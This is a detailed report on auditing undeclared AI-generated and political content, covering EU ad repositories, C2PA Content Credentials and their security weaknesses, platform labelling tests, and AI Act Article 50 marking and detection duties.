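X pointed to a more favourable test by Mozilla and CheckFirst, which had looked up ten ads seen by one user. Even if all ten were in the repository, about a quarter of all ads could still be missing, because a repository missing 26% of ads has a 5% chance of containing all ten. Mozilla and CheckFirst had also searched the day after the ads appeared, before most advertisers would have deleted anything.

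The European Commission found that ads could disappear from the repository over time. On 7 May 2024, it retrieved a report listing more than 260 ads that an account called HeroWarsWeb had shown in Germany. On 13 June, it requested a report for the same period and received an empty file, although some of the ads were less than a year old. An auditor who tests a repository only once would miss this. A better test is to record a sample of ads, then look them up the next day and again some months later.

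*Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT, compared the repositories of four other platforms (Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat) on 13 criteria and concluded that none fully complied with Article 39 as of April 2026.

| | Meta | TikTok | Google | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Any words, or advertiser | Any words, or advertiser | Advertiser or web address | Exact username |
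| Ad content | Complete | Video without its description, hashtags or link | Complete | Link sometimes missing |
| Targeting | Age, gender, location | Age, gender, country and some others | Broad categories only | Age, gender |
| Reach | Exact | Wide ranges | Wide ranges, one country at a time | Exact |

ÖIAT also searched the repositories for ads it had seen in the platforms' feeds. It couldn't find most of the Snapchat ads, and obvious search terms on TikTok often failed to return the relevant ads. Some ads that could be found on Meta later disappeared. ÖIAT does not say how many ads it checked, so these results can't be compared with Bouchaud's percentages. It rated only the browser versions of the repositories, and the APIs may do better or worse.

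Google's search, like the one for which the Commission fined X, requires an auditor to know the advertiser or its web address first. ÖIAT reported no finding against Google under Article 39. But if the court upholds the Commission's reading of the law in X's case, Google's search would be difficult to defend.

ÖIAT cites a December 2025 Reuters investigation as indicating that Meta deliberately removed fraudulent ads from its library to make scams look rarer to outside observers. Platforms should remove scams, but if Meta removes mainly those that an auditor's search terms would find, the library no longer fairly represents the ads that people see. This is another reason to collect ads from users' feeds as well as from the library.

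The section for commercial communications suggests how a self-declared AI field might work in practice. Meta, TikTok and Snapchat all have such a section, but ÖIAT found them practically unusable, mainly because creators don't label their paid posts properly and the platforms don't enforce the rule. Advertisers also declare the payer's name themselves, in a box that accepts any text. An AI field would probably need checks and penalties from the start, because otherwise the auditors' counts would mostly cover advertisers who chose to be honest.

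### Political ads that nobody declared

Two studies of Facebook measured how many political ads both the advertiser and the platform failed to label. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 33.8 million ads, 4.2 million of which counted as political, from 215,030 advertisers around the world. For ads that advertisers had not declared as political, it compared Facebook's decisions with the researchers' own judgement.

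For every 100 undeclared ads that Facebook classed as political, it missed 161 that it should have caught. Of the ads it did detect in the United States, 55% weren't political. Among clearly political pages, Facebook's miss rate in some countries was up to 53 times the US rate.

The second study, *No Embargo in Sight*, used the fuller library that Article 39 brought about. Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin of the research group AI Forensics published it in April 2024, before that year's European Parliament elections. They searched all kinds of ads in Meta's library for political messages and estimated that Meta caught fewer than 5% of undeclared political ads. They also traced a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that had reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany. A CheckFirst researcher told the European Commission that equivalent work on X would have required much better search functions,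 because X's tool couldn't find a campaign that nobody yet knew about.

Both studies depended on deciding which ads were political, and reasonable people disagree about an oil company's ad on energy policy or a charity's appeal for refugees. A narrower definition would change the numbers. An audit of undeclared AI use has a similar problem in deciding whether light editing counts. It is also harder because AI use may leave no visible trace, whereas a reader can usually see what an ad is about.

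### The end of political ads at Meta and Google in the EU

The EU then passed a regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. *Mapping Compliance* (2025) treats it and the DSA as parts of one framework for elections. The regulation requires every political ad to carry a label and a notice saying who paid, how much, and which election or law the ad concerns. It also restricts the use of personal data for targeting. The notice must state whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the ad, but it doesn't have to state whether AI made the ad.

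Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop before the rules took effect. It said the definition of political advertising was so broad that it couldn't reliably identify such ads at scale, that it lacked dependable data on local elections in 27 countries, and that the technical guidance might come too late. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop carrying both political ads and ads about social issues. It called the requirements unworkable and said the targeting limits would make ads less effective for campaigners and less relevant to users. Both companies had stopped by October 2025.

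Their complaint about the definition has some merit, since Facebook often misclassified ads under its own rules, and such mistakes could bring heavy fines under the regulation. But political ads were a small part of either company's business, so they lost little by leaving. An outsider can't tell how much they left because the rules were unworkable and how much because complying wasn't worth the expense.

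Auditors still need to look for political ads after the withdrawal, because advertisers can submit them without declaring them. This is now harder, because every political ad on these services in the EU is undeclared and there are no declared ads to compare it with. Political ads also break the platform's terms, so once the platform finds and removes one, the Article 39 exception applies and the repository should hide the ad's content, advertiser and payer. An auditor who wants to know which ads got past the ban therefore has to find them before the platform does.

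Google also reportedly removed its archive of past political ads in the EU, which went back to the 2019 European elections. Researchers had used it to compare parties' spending and messages across elections. Google had built the archive voluntarily, and Article 39 requires platforms to keep an ad available for only a year after it last ran. That period had ended by summer 2025 for ads around the June 2024 European Parliament elections, and by October 2026 for the last political ads Google showed in the EU.

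The new regulation has a much longer retention period of seven years, but it applies only to political ads published since the rules took effect, and Google and Meta no longer accept political ads. Anyone comparing AI use in the 2024 and 2029 European elections therefore has no legal guarantee that the 2024 ads will still exist. Meta has promised to keep political ads for seven years, but that promise is voluntary.

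Researchers can download their own copies while a repository is open, if it allows bulk downloads and includes the ads themselves. X's links would have been almost useless to save, since a link stops working once the advertiser deletes the post. A public body could also keep copies. The regulation provides for a central European repository of online political ads, which would be outside the platforms' control but can't recover the ads Google has already taken down.

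## Content Credentials: signed provenance records in media files

Content Credentials put the provenance record inside the media file, so in principle it goes wherever the file goes, and anyone with the file can read it. Google's archive of EU political ads, by contrast, sat on Google's own servers, which is why Google could take it down. The records, called manifests, follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the standard in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Google, Meta, OpenAI and camera makers such as Sony and Nikon have since joined. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) reported more than 6,000 members and affiliates with working applications.

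People who use Google Messages on Android can now read a photo's manifest by pressing and holding the photo, tapping "Info" and looking for "How this was made". Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, notes that the feature doesn't show whether a picture is real and shows nothing for a file without credentials. This is a lookup query about one file, whereas an auditor with thousands of files needs to know what the fields mean and how far to trust them.

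### How a manifest works

The basic unit in C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification is the assertion, a labelled statement about the file, such as which camera took it or what edits somebody made. One assertion ties the manifest to the file with a hash, a short code computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one.

The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each. The camera or software that produces the manifest signs the claim with a private key, which only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate where a certificate authority states that the key belongs to a named holder. C2PA keeps a list of the certificate authorities it trusts. A separate timestamp service can add a signed statement of the time.

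Since version 2.0 of the standard (January 2024), C2PA's default trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software, not people. A manifest on a campaign video may therefore name the company behind the AI tool without naming the campaign.

The `digitalSourceType` field records whether a file is AI-generated. C2PA's guidance for developers requires every standard manifest to state whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. If the software created a file with content in it, it must also fill in `digitalSourceType`. The value for the output of a generative model is `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, a term from a vocabulary of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry.

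A simplified manifest for an invented AI image could look like this, with the long codes shortened:

```
Manifest  urn:c2pa:5e7b...a322

  Assertions
    c2pa.actions.v2
        action              c2pa.created
        digitalSourceType   trainedAlgorithmicMedia
    c2pa.hash.data
        hash of the file    9f2c...

  Claim
    made by                 Example Image Maker 3.1
    created_assertions
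        c2pa.actions.v2     hash 41be...
        c2pa.hash.data      hash c07d...

  Signature
    signer                  Example AI Ltd
    certificate from        Example Certificate Authority
    timestamp               1 September 2026, 14:02 UTC
```

A program that checks manifests is called a validator. It works through the file roughly in the order that C2PA lists:

1. Find the latest manifest in the file and the claim inside it.
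2. Check the signature with the public key in Example AI's certificate, and check that a trusted authority issued the certificate.
3. Check the timestamp, and whether the certificate was in force at that moment.
4. Check whether the authority has since revoked the certificate, for instance because somebody stole the key.
5. Recompute the hash of each assertion and compare it with the claim (41be and c07d).
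6. Check the manifests of any older files that went into this one. The example has none.
7. Recompute the hash of the file and compare it with 9f2c.

Suppose somebody wants to pass the image off as a photograph. If they change a pixel, the file's hash changes and step 7 fails. If they replace `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` with the value for a camera photo, the hash of that assertion changes and step 5 fails. They could correct the hash in the claim, but then the signature no longer matches and step 2 fails. They can't make a new signature without Example AI's private key. It's much easier to delete the whole manifest, and C2PA acknowledges that the standard offers no protection against that.

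Editing software that follows C2PA's rules should leave the AI field, `digitalSourceType`, intact. When it builds a new file from an old one, it may remove some of the old assertions, for example to hide a location, but it must record the removal. It may not remove the hash of the file or the record of actions, which contains the AI field.

Auditors should also check which of a claim's lists an assertion is in. The signer vouches for everything under `created_assertions`. A claim can also have a `gathered_assertions` list for information from other sources, including anything a person typed in, which the signer doesn't vouch for. Since version 2.3 (December 2025), the record of actions can go in either list. Auditors should count entries in the two lists separately, because an AI declaration that a user typed in is about as reliable as the checkbox on Meta's ad form.

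### What a valid manifest proves

If every check passes, an auditor knows that someone with Example AI's key signed these statements about this file, and that nobody has since changed the parts that the hashes cover. The statements could still be false. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) stresses that valid provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The report is from Microsoft and one of its authors is C2PA's executive chair, so this caution does not come from opponents of the standard. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan et al., 2026) likewise notes that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the event happened. For example, a camera pointed at an AI image on a screen would correctly sign the result as a photograph.

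| Result | What the auditor learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, marked as AI-generated | The manifest declares AI generation | Whether there is a real photograph underneath |
| Valid, marked as a photograph | The manifest declares a camera capture | Whether the scene is real |
| Invalid | At least one check failed | Whether anyone tampered with the file |
| No manifest | Nothing about the file's origin | Whether AI made it |

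The last row matters most for counting undeclared AI. C2PA (2025) describes the standard as opt-in, so many tools write no manifest. In October 2025, the version of OpenAI's video generator Sora available to software developers added neither a manifest nor a visible watermark.

An AI mark can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. Someone embarrassed by a genuine photograph could make a trivial change to it with an AI editor and circulate the copy with its valid AI mark. Young and colleagues suggest that validators show which parts of the picture were edited, along with thumbnails of the original images.

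They also argue that trust in a manifest should depend on where it was signed. In their view, a conventional camera that works offline can't give high-confidence results unless secure hardware protects the signing process. Version 2.3 of the standard allows certificates to reflect the security of the device. An AI company that signs images on its own servers can protect its key better than a camera in its owner's hands can, so the company's AI mark will often be stronger evidence than a camera's mark.

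### Forged marks and honest files that fail

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency (NSA). They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of C2PA's certification programme. They also used formal methods, which model a protocol mathematically to test whether an attacker could defeat it.

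C2PA has two security goals: validators should detect any tampering with the manifest and any change to the parts of the file that the hash covers. Golaszewski and colleagues added three that they consider essential: the signer and validator should agree on the time, validators should agree with each other, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five. Accepting a stolen key is enough to defeat them all, because the validator will then accept whatever the thief signs with it.

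Validators can accept a key even after an authority revokes its certificate, because C2PA doesn't require them to check for revocation. Adam Horshack showed how to use a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the image's signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

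C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is to ask a server about a particular certificate, which tells the server's operator what the user is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer revocation lists, which C2PA forbids. With these, a validator would download the full list of revoked certificates and search it privately. Auditors could also check thousands of files against one download.

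Attackers can also replace the timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. When the researchers altered the timestamp on an image, validators displayed the new date with no warning. An auditor therefore could not safely use a C2PA timestamp to check the creation date that Colorado requires in a political deepfake's metadata. Unreliable dates also make revocation harder to apply, since an auditor may need to know whether a company signed a file before or after it lost control of its key.

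Signers can leave parts of a file out of the hash, which leaves those parts unprotected. This lets a photographer, for example, delete the location later without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left out the location, and when the researchers changed it, a validator displayed the false one. Under C2PA's specification, signers should cover such metadata where possible, and they vouch for a location only if they put it in a signed assertion. Auditors should therefore disregard a location that appears anywhere else.

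These attacks are a serious problem for a court or a newsroom, but they matter less to an auditor counting AI-marked files, because people who want to deceive usually have more to gain from removing an AI mark than from forging one. Faults that affect honest files are likely to distort the count more than these attacks do.

One such fault is that validators disagree. Golaszewski and colleagues found images that one validator marked valid and another invalid, and tools that gave conflicting results on whether AI had made an image. The specification allows this because a validator has to support only one version of the standard and may ignore anything in a manifest that it doesn't support. A validator that doesn't recognise a newer form of the actions record could therefore miss the AI field inside it. Two auditors could get different totals from the same 10,000 files, so they should publish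 which validator, version and trust list they used.

Manifests can also stop validating with age, partly because certificates expire. An image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues compare this failure with US retention rules of 22 months for election records, 25 months for financial records and two years for political ads. The EU's retention rule for political ads is seven years.

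Under C2PA's specification, validators can check a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted timestamp, since the timestamp shows that the certificate was valid when the signer used it. But the timestamp is optional, and the study showed that attackers can replace it. For now, auditors would do best to validate each file on the day they collect it and save both the manifest and the result.

Validation can also reveal what an auditor is investigating. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) reports that web-based validators receive the full media file, the user's IP address and the time of the check. Even validators that ran on the user's own device contacted a server every minute during a session. An auditor who used a company's validator to examine that company's images would therefore reveal to the company which images were under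 review. Offline validation would avoid this and is one of C2PA's design goals, but an offline validator can't check with a server whether a certificate has been revoked.

### C2PA's position and later fixes

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the study. Its public case for trusting manifests relies heavily on its conformance programme, which has certified products since late 2025. In February 2026, C2PA said the programme helps ensure that products with a Content Credentials badge handle the data accurately. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, presents the programme as part of a shift from "supported" to "truly 'relied upon.'"

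Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products. Nobody examines the source code or tests how the product works, and the programme sets no security requirements for validators. The contradictory results from certified validators strongly support their view. Young and colleagues point out that the programme now defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates. This is progress, but it doesn't make validators agree.

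Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard and the Pixel 10 Pro later adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.3 lets signers state which version of the standard a manifest follows, because missing version numbers were, according to the researchers, behind some of the contradictory results. But the field is optional and validators may ignore it. Version 2.3 also gave signers more ways to leave parts of a file out of the hash. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4 (April 2026) addressed none of their concerns. They still consider C2PA promising, but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

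### What platforms do with manifests

An auditor cannot use a manifest that the platform has deleted. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora and confirmed that the file's manifest named OpenAI and recorded that the video was made with generative AI. It then posted the video to eight social platforms using the default settings.

All eight platforms removed the manifest. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, an "Altered or synthetic content" label that they had to open the video's description to see. Meta and Pinterest had promised to label AI images but not videos, so the labelling test was stricter than their promises.

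Jia and colleagues offer a way to measure this kind of loss. They define the durability of a mark as the probability that it is still readable after the file's usual journey, if it was readable at the start:

- Durability = P(readable after upload, given readable before upload)

In The Washington Post's test, none of the eight platforms kept the manifest. The test used only one video, which isn't enough to estimate a general rate. But platforms process uploads automatically, so a similar clip posted the same way would probably have lost its manifest too.

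A platform can still read a manifest before removing it and use it to label the post. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Some platforms may therefore already have the information an auditor would want.

Indicator tested platforms' AI labels over three weeks in autumn 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

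In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. The results depended on the AI tool, the platform and the device used for the upload.

### Two formats for one field

IPTC traced many of the missed labels to a mismatch between formats. OpenAI and Google put the `digitalSourceType` value in a C2PA manifest. Meta AI uses the same vocabulary but writes the value in the older IPTC metadata fields that photo software uses for captions and credits. A platform that reads only one format misses the AI marks in the other.

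The table combines Indicator's March percentages with IPTC's account of the same audit. A dash means that IPTC gave no result.

| Platform | Share labelled | OpenAI files (C2PA) | Google files (C2PA) | Meta AI files (IPTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All | All | None |
| Pinterest | 67% | All | None | Labelled |
| YouTube | About 50% | All | – | None |
| TikTok | About 33% | – | – | None |
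| Instagram | 14% of images | Apparently none | Apparently none | Some |

Pinterest reads both formats but missed Google's files, because Google follows a different version of the C2PA standard than OpenAI does and writes more complex assertions. Golaszewski and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between versions among validators.

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised files from two of the three AI companies, which would explain why both scored 67% if each company's tools supplied about a third of the files. In that case, the percentage depends as much on Indicator's choice of files as on the platforms. LinkedIn would label 90% of the AI files people post there if 90% came from Google and OpenAI tools with their manifests intact, but only 50% if half came from Meta AI. To estimate a real-world rate, an auditor needs to know the mix of tools people use, which these audits didn't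 measure.

Indicator knew that every file in its audits was AI-made, so it didn't have to guess, as the University of Washington researchers did with campaign images. But the audits can't show how often platforms label genuine photographs by mistake, because they didn't include any.

IPTC recommends that AI tools write the value in both formats. That would probably increase the number of labels quickly, since Instagram and LinkedIn could each keep reading the format they already support. IPTC has an interest in keeping its own format in use, but its advice is sensible. But ordinary IPTC metadata has no signature, so anybody can add or change the value without leaving a trace. Auditors should therefore record which format each AI label came from.

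Companies are still making new voluntary commitments to C2PA, which announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Membership is weak evidence of better labelling, because Meta was already on the committee when Indicator found that Meta's meta.ai tool apparently wrote no C2PA manifests. Some governments are now replacing these voluntary commitments with legal duties.

### Lookups without a list

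C2PA addresses lost manifests by keeping another copy elsewhere. NSA's *Content Credentials*, an information sheet written with partner agencies, describes "durable" credentials, which add a watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a code computed from the content, so it can still match after a platform compresses or resizes the file. If a platform has stripped the manifest, a program can use the watermark or fingerprint to find the stored copy.

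Young and colleagues favour combining a manifest with a watermark. They consider fingerprints too unreliable for high-confidence results and too expensive at scale, though useful to investigators who examine individual files by hand. They also recommend that platforms let users download the complete manifest, which would have solved the problem in The Washington Post's test.

All of these remedies help an auditor who already has a file. C2PA defines a manifest repository as a store that users can search with a content binding, which is a hash, watermark or fingerprint of the file. An auditor can submit a video and ask for its manifest, but can't use this search to find which videos posted in September carry an AI mark, because there is no file to start from.

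C2PA publishes some lists, including its trust lists and a registry of certified products and certificate authorities. An auditor could use these to count the certified tools that can sign manifests, but not the files those tools have signed. Indicator reports that companies have already applied billions of machine-readable AI marks. No public index lists the marked files, and Young and colleagues say that how best to organise manifest stores, centrally or not, still needs research.

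A platform's index of public posts would be more useful and less intrusive than an AI company's list of everything its tools sign, which would include private images that users never published. When a file is uploaded, the platform could record the manifest's unique identifier, signer and `digitalSourceType` value, and whether the manifest was valid, before deleting the manifest. If the platform also recorded the date and any label it applied, an auditor could ask how many posts arrived with an AI mark last month and how many of those the platform labelled.

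Auditors could test such an index by posting their own test files, as Indicator did. If an auditor posted 200 marked files and found 180 of them in the index, the platform would be recording about 90% of files of that kind. The other 20 might be missing because of an unsupported format or a fault in an upload route.

Planted files wouldn't reveal every gap in the index. If someone downloads an AI video from a platform that strips manifests, then reposts it on another, the second platform receives no manifest to index. Unless it can recover the mark from a watermark or fingerprint, it will record the video as unmarked.

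## Laws that require AI output to carry machine-readable marks

Until recently, most companies that marked their AI images did so by choice. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires companies that offer generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on its output. California has a similar law, and China has had one since September 2025. Auditors should therefore find marks on many more files, but none of the three laws gives them a list of those files.

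### What Article 50 requires

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, and deployers, which use AI systems professionally. Providers must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text so that software can recognise them, and must give people a way to detect the marks. Deployers must tell people when an image, video or recording is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

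An AI-made picture needs a visible label only if it is a deepfake, meaning that it resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. A picture of a dragon needs only the machine-readable mark, so a marked file without a label is not evidence that anybody broke the law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" broadly, so that a realistic person who never lived can count, while an elephant driving a car does not. Deepfakes in satire and art need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Even when software finds the mark, a person has to decide whether the file is a deepfake.

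The text exception is even harder to check from outside. Two news sites could publish the same AI-written article without a label, one lawfully after an editor's review and the other unlawfully after a quick grammar check. An auditor would need the publishers' internal records to tell which site broke the law.

Many people who spread deepfakes have no duty to label them. The EU's final guidelines exempt deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media. An influencer who regularly earns money from posting counts as a professional and has to label them. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, published in June, Garina (2026) read the draft guidelines as possibly covering individuals who publish deepfakes on matters of public interest.

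Platforms that only distribute what others have made are not deployers. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to. A company that orders an ad from an agency and leaves the use of AI to the agency is also not a deployer, so the payer named in an ad repository may not be the organisation that had to label the ad.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law had given providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Nobody has to mark content from before 2 August retroactively. An auditor who compares September 2026 with January 2027 may therefore find a higher share of marked files in January, even if people posted the same amount of AI content in both months.

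National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules, but the EU's AI Office is responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can file a complaint, so a researcher who finds unmarked output can report it to an authority with legal powers.

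### What signatories have to do and what they may do

Article 50 does not specify a marking technique. Six independent experts wrote a voluntary code that provides the details, and the European Commission published it in June 2026. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in early July. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while others have to justify their own methods.

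By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok are not on the list, but they must still obey Article 50 if they offer generative AI in the EU.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, uses "will" for measures that signatories must carry out and "encouraged" or "may" for voluntary ones.

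| Subject | "Will" | "Encouraged" or "may" |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Record whether AI made or altered the content, with a signature and, where possible, a timestamp | Name the AI system and company, describe the edits, give the model version |
| Watermark | Add one to images, audio, video and all but very short text | Build it into the model itself |
| Existing metadata | Try to keep it when a user feeds a marked file into the AI system | Preserve it on the signatory's own platform or search engine |
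| Detector | Offer one free of charge | Make it available inside other companies' platforms |
| Logs and fingerprints | Protect privacy if they keep any | Keep them at all |

The code normally requires both metadata and a watermark, because metadata is easy to remove and a watermark holds less information. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), which includes many social media posts, needs no mark because current watermarks are too unreliable at that length.

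The compulsory metadata is little more than a yes-or-no field. An auditor could use it to count AI files and could often identify the company from the certificate behind the signature. But to count files by model, or to distinguish a fully synthetic video from one with a single altered face, the auditor would need fields that signatories are allowed to omit.

The biggest weakness for auditors is that platforms don't have to preserve metadata. Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have both signed the code. Their AI tools have to write signed metadata into a file, but their platforms can delete it on upload without breaking the code. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test deleted it.

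The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and the European Commission suggests that they use the new marks for this. This could put some pressure on platforms to read the marks, but it does not require them to keep the marks in the file or report how many they found.

### What the detectors offer

The code's rules on detectors are much more generous to auditors. The code requires every signatory to provide free, unlimited access to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups (Bontcheva and colleagues). Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge other heavy users if the detector is expensive to run. Because text detectors give less reliable results, signatories may limit access to them to verified experts, including researchers and the media.

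A signatory can publish a specification, release software or run an online service that programs can query. Where technically feasible, the result must show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. This would help an auditor see how much a platform's stripping of metadata matters. If most files from a platform have a watermark but no metadata, the platform has probably removed the metadata.

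Users can also download a signed copy of the result, which must include a hash of the file, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector. If a company disputes a researcher's findings, the researcher can produce the exact file and the signed result, and anyone can check that the hashes match. An online detector must normally delete its own copy of the file immediately after the check.

A signatory that replaces a detector must make sure the new one still recognises old marks. If the signatory goes out of business, it must give the detector to the authorities. A regulator should therefore be able to check a 2026 video in 2030, but a journalist may not be if the company has closed.

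For now, an auditor with a file of unknown origin may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for example with a common way to send queries, a shared detector, or a readable signal in the file that shows which detector to use.

Detectors are not always available or accurate. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an August 2026 search, carried out with the human rights group WITNESS, for public detectors from 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Midjourney and the music generator Suno. They found six detectors and ran 243 tests. Only one detector recognised all the images that its own company's AI tool had made.

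Indicator considers the seven missing detectors an apparent breach of current law. The claim is more convincing for California, whose law applied immediately, than for the EU, where older systems had until December. The test results are also hard to interpret without error counts, because a detector that missed one image and one that missed dozens would both fall short of a perfect score. But a "no mark found" result is clearly as inconclusive as a missing manifest.

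The code is unlikely to establish how accurate these detectors are. Signatories have to measure the detectors' error rates, but there is no common benchmark yet, so they may use their own tests. They must show their documentation to the authorities on request, but the code doesn't require them to publish the results. Researchers who want error rates will probably have to produce their own test files, as Indicator did.

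### Counting unlabelled deepfakes on one platform

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) argue in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much synthetic content is circulating than to judging individual files. They compare this to testing wastewater to track a disease through a town. A few missed watermarks could be disastrous in a court case but may hardly affect an estimate based on thousands of files. But an auditor needs a fair sample of what people posted to make such an estimate, and free detectors don't supply one.

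Suppose people posted 10 million public images and videos on one platform in March 2027, and an EU authority wants to know what share of the deepfakes among them had no label. The authority needs a random sample of, say, 20,000 of the posted images and videos, along with any labels viewers saw. Neither Article 50 nor the code requires the platform to provide this sample. If the platform refuses, the authority needs some other legal power, and a researcher may have to rely on keyword searches that don't produce a random sample.

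If the platform cooperates, the authority can then check 20,000 files with 13 detectors in only about three days, at one query per second for 260,000 queries. Suppose the detectors find marks in 1,500 files. The authority's staff review all 1,500 and decide that 300 are deepfakes, while the rest are cartoons, product pictures and other content that needs no label. Of the 300 deepfakes, 200 (67%) have no label.

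This result leaves out deepfakes without a readable mark. Some come from models that people run on their own computers, and some have lost their marks. The staff therefore inspect 1,000 of the other 18,500 files, chosen at random, and find ten deepfakes, eight of them unlabelled. The authority can then estimate the total in the sample:

- Deepfakes without a detected mark: 10 / 1,000 × 18,500 = 185
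- Of these, unlabelled: 8 / 1,000 × 18,500 = 148
- Share of all deepfakes unlabelled: (200 + 148) / (300 + 185) = 72%

The detectors found only 300 of an estimated 485 deepfakes, or 62%. The estimate of 485 is uncertain because it depends on just ten files. The 95% confidence interval for the number of unmarked deepfakes is about 90 to 340, so the whole sample could contain about 390 to 640. The staff may also miss convincing deepfakes that have no mark to alert them, which would make the true total even higher.

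False alarms could also cause trouble. If each detector wrongly flagged one unmarked file in 1,000, the 13 detectors together would produce about 240 false alarms among 18,500 files. If a detector wrongly flagged a genuine photograph of a minister, the staff would be unable to tell it from an unlabelled deepfake. Susser and colleagues explain that designers can often guarantee a very low false positive rate for watermarks, because the detector looks for a deliberately added pattern. At a rate of one in a million, the authority should expect fewer than one false alarm. But the code sets no maximum false positive rate, so the authority would need to ask each company for its rate.

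The authority still doesn't know how many people broke the law, because private individuals are exempt. Suppose its staff look at the accounts behind the 300 marked deepfakes, and that every account posted its own work:

| Who posted it | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Business or other professional | 60 | 50 |
| Private individual | 30 | 120 |
| Unclear | 10 | 30 |

If all the unclear accounts with labels are professional and all those without labels are private, professionals left 50 of 120 deepfakes unlabelled, or 42%. In the opposite case, they left 80 of 140 unlabelled, or 57%. Both figures are below the 67% unlabelled rate for all marked deepfakes. An authority that reported 67% as the rate of non-compliance would overstate it, even if the detectors had made no mistakes. Some of the remaining cases might also be lawful satire with a less prominent disclosure that the staff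 overlooked.

The marks can't identify the professionals. The European Commission wants marks to show how somebody made the content, not who made it, and advises companies not to process information about the creator to mark content. The authority therefore has to get that information from the platform or the account's public profile.

### China and California

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms a much larger role. AI companies must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public. They must also write an AI label, their own name or code, and a content number into the file's metadata, but watermarks are optional. A national standard, GB 45438-2025, puts the metadata entries in a field called `AIGC`.

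When somebody uploads a file, the platform has to check this metadata and add a notice to the post. The notice depends on the evidence:

- The metadata has an AI label: the content is AI-generated.
- It has none, but the user declares AI use: the content may be AI-generated.
- Neither applies, but the platform detects signs of AI: the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

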